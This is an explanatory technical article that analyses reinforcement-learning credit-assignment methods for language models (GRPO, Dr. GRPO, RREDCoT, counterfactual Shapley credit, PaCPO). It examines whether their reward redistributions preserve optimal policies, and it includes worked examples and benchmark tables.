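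Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no separate network to estimate values. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and that of the others is about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a decisive step gets the same credit as a digression. GRPO then divides each token's contribution to the update by the response's length.

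### How RREDCoT scores a line of reasoning

Ielanskyi and colleagues try to give the decisive steps more credit. Their method, RREDCoT, splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring pieces where the model's next-token predictions were least uncertain, until it reaches a set number of segments. After each segment, it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and to a worked reference solution. The first probability estimates the score if the model answered immediately, and the second is a proxy for the value of reasoning further. A segment's raw reward is the change in the sum of these two probabilities over that segment.

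This takes little compute because the model only has to evaluate existing text. In one analysis, sampling 20 completions from each of up to 40 points per response took about 80 GPU-hours, while computing RREDCoT's scores took about 0.3. However, the method needs a reference solution and can undervalue a correct approach that differs from it. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions.

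They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 500 steps with each method. The table gives the share of correct answers over eight attempts per question.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | .692 | .850 | .908 |
| AIME25 | .429 | .600 | .583 |
| AIME26 | .267 | .442 | .475 |
| Minerva | .906 | .915 | .935 |
| MATH500 | .781 | .804 | .823 |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests. Each AIME test has 30 questions, so the differences are 14 more correct attempts out of 240 on AIME24, 4 fewer on AIME25 and 8 more on AIME26. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and the comparison doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same amount. The two methods used different learning rates, but GRPO did worse at RREDCoT's rate, so the difference doesn't seem to have disadvantaged GRPO.

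A smaller experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared RREDCoT with published models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. RREDCoT scored higher on three tests and lower on two. These results suggest that the segment scores contain useful information, but they don't show whether the method preserves the optimal policy.

### Must the weights sum to 1?

RREDCoT multiplies each token's gradient by the response's advantage and a weight σ. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that the weights in a response must sum to 1 for return-equivalence, and that RUDDER's Theorem 1 then guarantees the same optimal policy. GRPO satisfies this condition because it gives each token of an *L*-token response a weight of 1/*L*. They say that two GRPO variants break the condition and therefore change the optimal policy. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and BNPO,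 as they describe it, divides by the number of tokens in the batch.

This would be right if the weights were rewards. Under Dr. GRPO, a correct 100-token response would then earn ten times as much as a correct 10-token response. But in a policy gradient, the number that multiplies a token's gradient is the reward-to-go, not the token's own reward. If W_t is the multiplier for token *t*, the corresponding rewards are

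r_t = W_t − W_{t+1}, with W_{T+1} = 0

These rewards add up to W₁, the multiplier on the first token. So the return stays the same, apart from a constant factor, if the first multiplier is that constant times the original return. The sum of the multipliers doesn't matter. (The rewards must also be causal, as usual.)

Using the same multiplier for every token in a response corresponds to giving all the reward at the last token. The table shows the multipliers for two correct responses, before GRPO and its variants subtract the mean. The Dr. GRPO multipliers are calculated with a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, and the BNPO multipliers with a batch of only these two responses.

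| Method | Each token, 10-token response | Each token, 100-token response | Sum, 10 tokens | Sum, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| BNPO | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The first two columns also show the returns that the updates correspond to. Dr. GRPO gives both correct responses the same return, as the original task does, although its weights don't sum to 1. GRPO's weights do sum to 1, but it gives the short response ten times the return of the long one.

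*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO for this reason. It derives the policy gradient for a single final reward, which has no division by response length. Replacing the length with a constant only rescales the update, like a change in the learning rate. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the direction of the average update either. Because the mean includes the response's own reward, the subtraction shrinks the average update to three-quarters of its size in a group of four. Dr. GRPO therefore doesn't change the optimal policy.

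A long response increases BNPO's divisor for its own batch, so the divisor is not quite constant. The effect is small in large batches. With 1,000 responses averaging 55 tokens, replacing a 10-token response with a 100-token one raises the divisor by about 0.16 percent.

Liu and colleagues also remove the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives some questions more weight than others. If one of eight responses is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and if four are correct it is 0.5, so the first question's update is divided by a smaller number. A model with limited capacity may then favour very hard or very easy questions over those of medium difficulty, even though the original objective counts them equally.

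### What dividing by length does to learning

With GRPO, tokens in a short correct response are reinforced more strongly than those in a long correct one, and tokens in a long wrong response are penalized less than those in a short wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test questions. Responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had also lengthened during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. The experiment suggests that part of such growth can come from the length division.

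A biased update can still improve the model. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) works out when it does. If all correct responses have one length and all wrong responses have another, a small step along the average update always raises the success rate. The step can fail to do so only if length varies among the correct responses or among the wrong ones.

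In one of his examples, a model gives a wrong 100-token answer 10 percent of the time, a correct 1-token answer 10 percent of the time, and a correct 100-token answer 80 percent of the time. The update pushes very strongly toward the short correct answer. Raising its probability takes probability mostly from the most common alternative, the long correct answer. The long correct answer loses so much that the wrong answer becomes more likely, and the success rate falls. This happens only if the other answers are more than about 33 times as long as the short one, so the update would still help if the short answer had 10 tokens.

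A tenfold difference in length is enough if the trainer subtracts one average from the rewards for all questions, as some methods with a single response per question do. Take Schwab's example with both lengths multiplied by ten. On one question in four, the model is equally likely to give a 100-token response that is right 25 percent of the time or a 10-token response that is right 50 percent of the time. It always gets the other questions right, so its average score is about 0.84.

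| | 100 tokens, 25% right | 10 tokens, 50% right |
|---|---|---|
| One average for all questions, divided by length | −0.0059 | −0.034 |
| One average for all questions, divided by 100 | −0.0059 | −0.0034 |
| The question's own average, divided by length | −0.0013 | 0.0125 |

In the first row, both responses get a negative multiplier, but the better one's is more negative, so the model shifts toward the worse response. A constant divisor corrects this. Subtracting the question's own average, as GRPO does, also corrects it, although the three-answer example shows that subtracting the average isn't always enough.

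Schwab also proves that GRPO's length-normalised update usually isn't the gradient of any objective. If the update didn't subtract the average score, it would maximise the expected reward divided by length, and a 10-token response that is right 20 percent of the time would score higher than a 100-token response that is always right. Subtracting the average corrects much of this distortion, but the average is divided by length too. As a result, the update is the gradient of an objective only if the gradients of the success rate and of the average inverse length always lie along the same line. Because the update generally doesn't maximise any modified return, comparing optimal policies can't show how well it will work. In a simulation by Schwab, length-normalised training first lowered the success rate but later overtook training without length normalisation.

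### When a step's own reward is enough

If RREDCoT's weighted rewards summed to the return, a learner that maximised the whole return would keep the same optimal policy. But RREDCoT multiplies each token's gradient only by that token's share of the reward. Suppose the first token decides whether the answer is correct, but all the weight is on the last token. The weights sum to 1, but the first token gets no update, so the model never learns to choose the right first token.

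Using only a step's own reward is justified when κ, the expected future reward, is zero after every step. The optimal reward v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t) is then the token's advantage, so a learner can use it as the multiplier. These multipliers sum to the final score minus the model's initial chance of success. If that chance is 0.6, they sum to 0.4 for a correct response (score 1) and −0.6 for a wrong one (score 0).

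Weights that sum to 1 can still give the right update. Suppose we divide each change in value by the signed total of the changes, then multiply by the final score minus the initial chance of success. The two factors cancel, leaving the correct advantages. (In practice, a trainer would have to handle totals close to zero.)

RREDCoT's Qwen3-4B experiment instead used L1 normalisation, which divides by the sum of the absolute values. Suppose three segments change the chance of success by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. Their absolute values sum to 1, so L1 normalisation leaves them unchanged, and the weights sum to 0.6. Whenever a response contains both helpful and harmful segments, L1-normalised weights do not meet the paper's own condition.

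A more serious problem can arise when the advantage and a segment's weight are both negative. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.6 and one of its segments has a weight of −0.2, the product is +0.12, and the update reinforces a segment that made success less likely. Dividing by the signed total avoids this, because that total is also negative for a wrong response. L1 normalisation therefore needs either a non-negative reward as the other factor or a separate correction for the sign.

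The smaller experiment used softmax, which gives positive weights that do sum to 1. In that experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much each segment contributed to the model's own answer, not to the correct one, so the segments that led most strongly to a wrong answer get the largest penalty. But in a correct response, even a segment that made the answer less likely gets some reinforcement. For the three changes above, softmax would give the harmful segment a weight of 0.21. RREDCoT may well be a useful way to emphasise important steps, but the guarantee of Theorem 1 doesn't apply to either experiment.

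### Credit that depends on the policy

Counterfactual Shapley credit, Li and colleagues' method for dividing an episode's return among its actions, comes closer to a true advantage. It replaces some actions with new choices from a baseline policy and simulates the outcome. An action's credit is the drop in return from replacing it, averaged over all combinations of other actions that could also be replaced. The simulation reuses the original random events until its states or actions differ from those in the original episode.

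Two results support the claim that this preserves the optimal policy. According to Lemma 3.5, multiplying each action's gradient by its own credit gives the same average update as multiplying it by the whole return. According to Theorem 3.7, the optimal policies are the same. The main assumption, that the random events at different steps are independent, doesn't restrict which tasks the method can handle.

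The proof of the lemma multiplies the sum of all credits by the sum of all gradient terms. That product also includes one action's credit times another action's gradient, which the lemma leaves out. A two-step example shows that the difference matters. The return is 1 if both choices are right and 0 otherwise, the state records the first choice, and the policy makes each right choice half the time. In training, the current policy is also the baseline. After a right first choice, the credits are:

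| Second choice | Return | Credit for the first action | Credit for the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

Getting the second choice right raises the return by 1 but raises that action's credit by only 0.75. The other 0.25 goes to the first action, which the agent has already taken. The average update for the second choice is therefore three-quarters of the correct size, and the lemma's equation does not hold.

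The direction is still correct. When the state records the whole history, an action's average credit is its true advantage multiplied by the probability that the replaced earlier actions come out the same as before. This factor is positive and doesn't depend on the current action, but it can be very small. If each earlier choice had a probability of one half, the hundredth action would get about 2 percent of its correct advantage. A policy with separate parameters for each state would still improve, but slowly at late steps. A language model shares parameters across all steps, so the uneven factors could also change the balance between early and late decisions.

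The theorem's proof has a separate gap because it assumes that changing the policy doesn't affect the baseline's expected return. When the policy is its own baseline, the baseline's expected return changes with the policy's, so the expected total credit is always zero. Freezing a copy of the policy as the baseline during each update fixes this part of the argument.

Li and colleagues tested the method on small artificial tasks, not on language models. In a 100-step task where one branch rewards skill and the other luck, it outperformed all the other methods, including RUDDER, when the rewards were noisy. Without noise, several of the others matched or beat it. In another task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting small immediate rewards, and every run began with one successful example. Only counterfactual credit combined with prioritised replay of important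 episodes worked for chains longer than 10, and the other methods' performance had collapsed by length 15. But each episode required 16 extra simulations, and the method had no advantage in total simulation once those were counted. Its performance also fell on the longest chains, because randomly replacing actions rarely preserved a successful sequence.

### Turn-by-turn rewards in paired conversations

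The exact total is easier to verify in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, in which Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to agree on a plan with a partner who has private information. For example, a colleague asks for help with a presentation, and the right plan depends on whether she can attend. Each scenario has two versions, or worlds, that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both.

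After each turn, PaCPO prompts the model, outside the conversation, for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The potential is 0.25 if the plan works in the model's own world. Once the model has had access to the deciding fact in both worlds, PaCPO adds 0.10 if the plan works but the plan from the other world wouldn't, and subtracts 0.10 in the reverse case. The reward for each turn is the change in potential. The potential is zero at the start and end, and the last turn also receives the original reward. In one example, the potentials after three turns are 0.25, 0.35 and 0, and the original reward is 1. The redistributed rewards are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, which add up to 1.

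Kang and colleagues use γ = 1, so every conversation keeps its exact total reward, however poor the tentative plans are. The theorem doesn't require the partner's replies to be predictable. The potential depends on the parallel conversation in the other world, but not on later turns in the current one, so the redistribution is causal. A learner that maximises the total therefore has the same optimal policy as before.

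However, the training procedure then averages the update over the tokens in each conversation, which brings back the division by length that Liu and colleagues criticise in GRPO. A token in a 100-token conversation counts a tenth as much as a token in a 10-token one, even though the rewards in each conversation sum to the exact total. So although the reward preserves the objective, the update no longer follows the objective's gradient.

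The table shows how many of 240 test tasks each method solved. A task counts as solved if the plan worked and the conversation supported it. Each method trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 384 conversations.

| Method | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49 | 20.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | 51 | 21.3% |
| PPO | 60 | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 63 | 26.3% |
| PaCPO | 68 | 28.3% |

PPO is the most direct comparison because PaCPO uses the same learning algorithm and changes only when the reward arrives. Their scores differ by 8 tasks, or 3.3 percentage points. If the results on different tasks were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 4 points. The main comparison also used only one training seed. Moving the same credits to randomly chosen turns reduced the score to 26.3 percent, which suggests that timing matters, but this drop is also within the noise. PaCPO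 also needs extra computation for the tentative plans.

Dr. GRPO solved 12 fewer tasks than GRPO, although its update is closer to the true gradient. With so little training, this is weak evidence against Dr. GRPO, but an unbiased update doesn't guarantee a better result after a short run.
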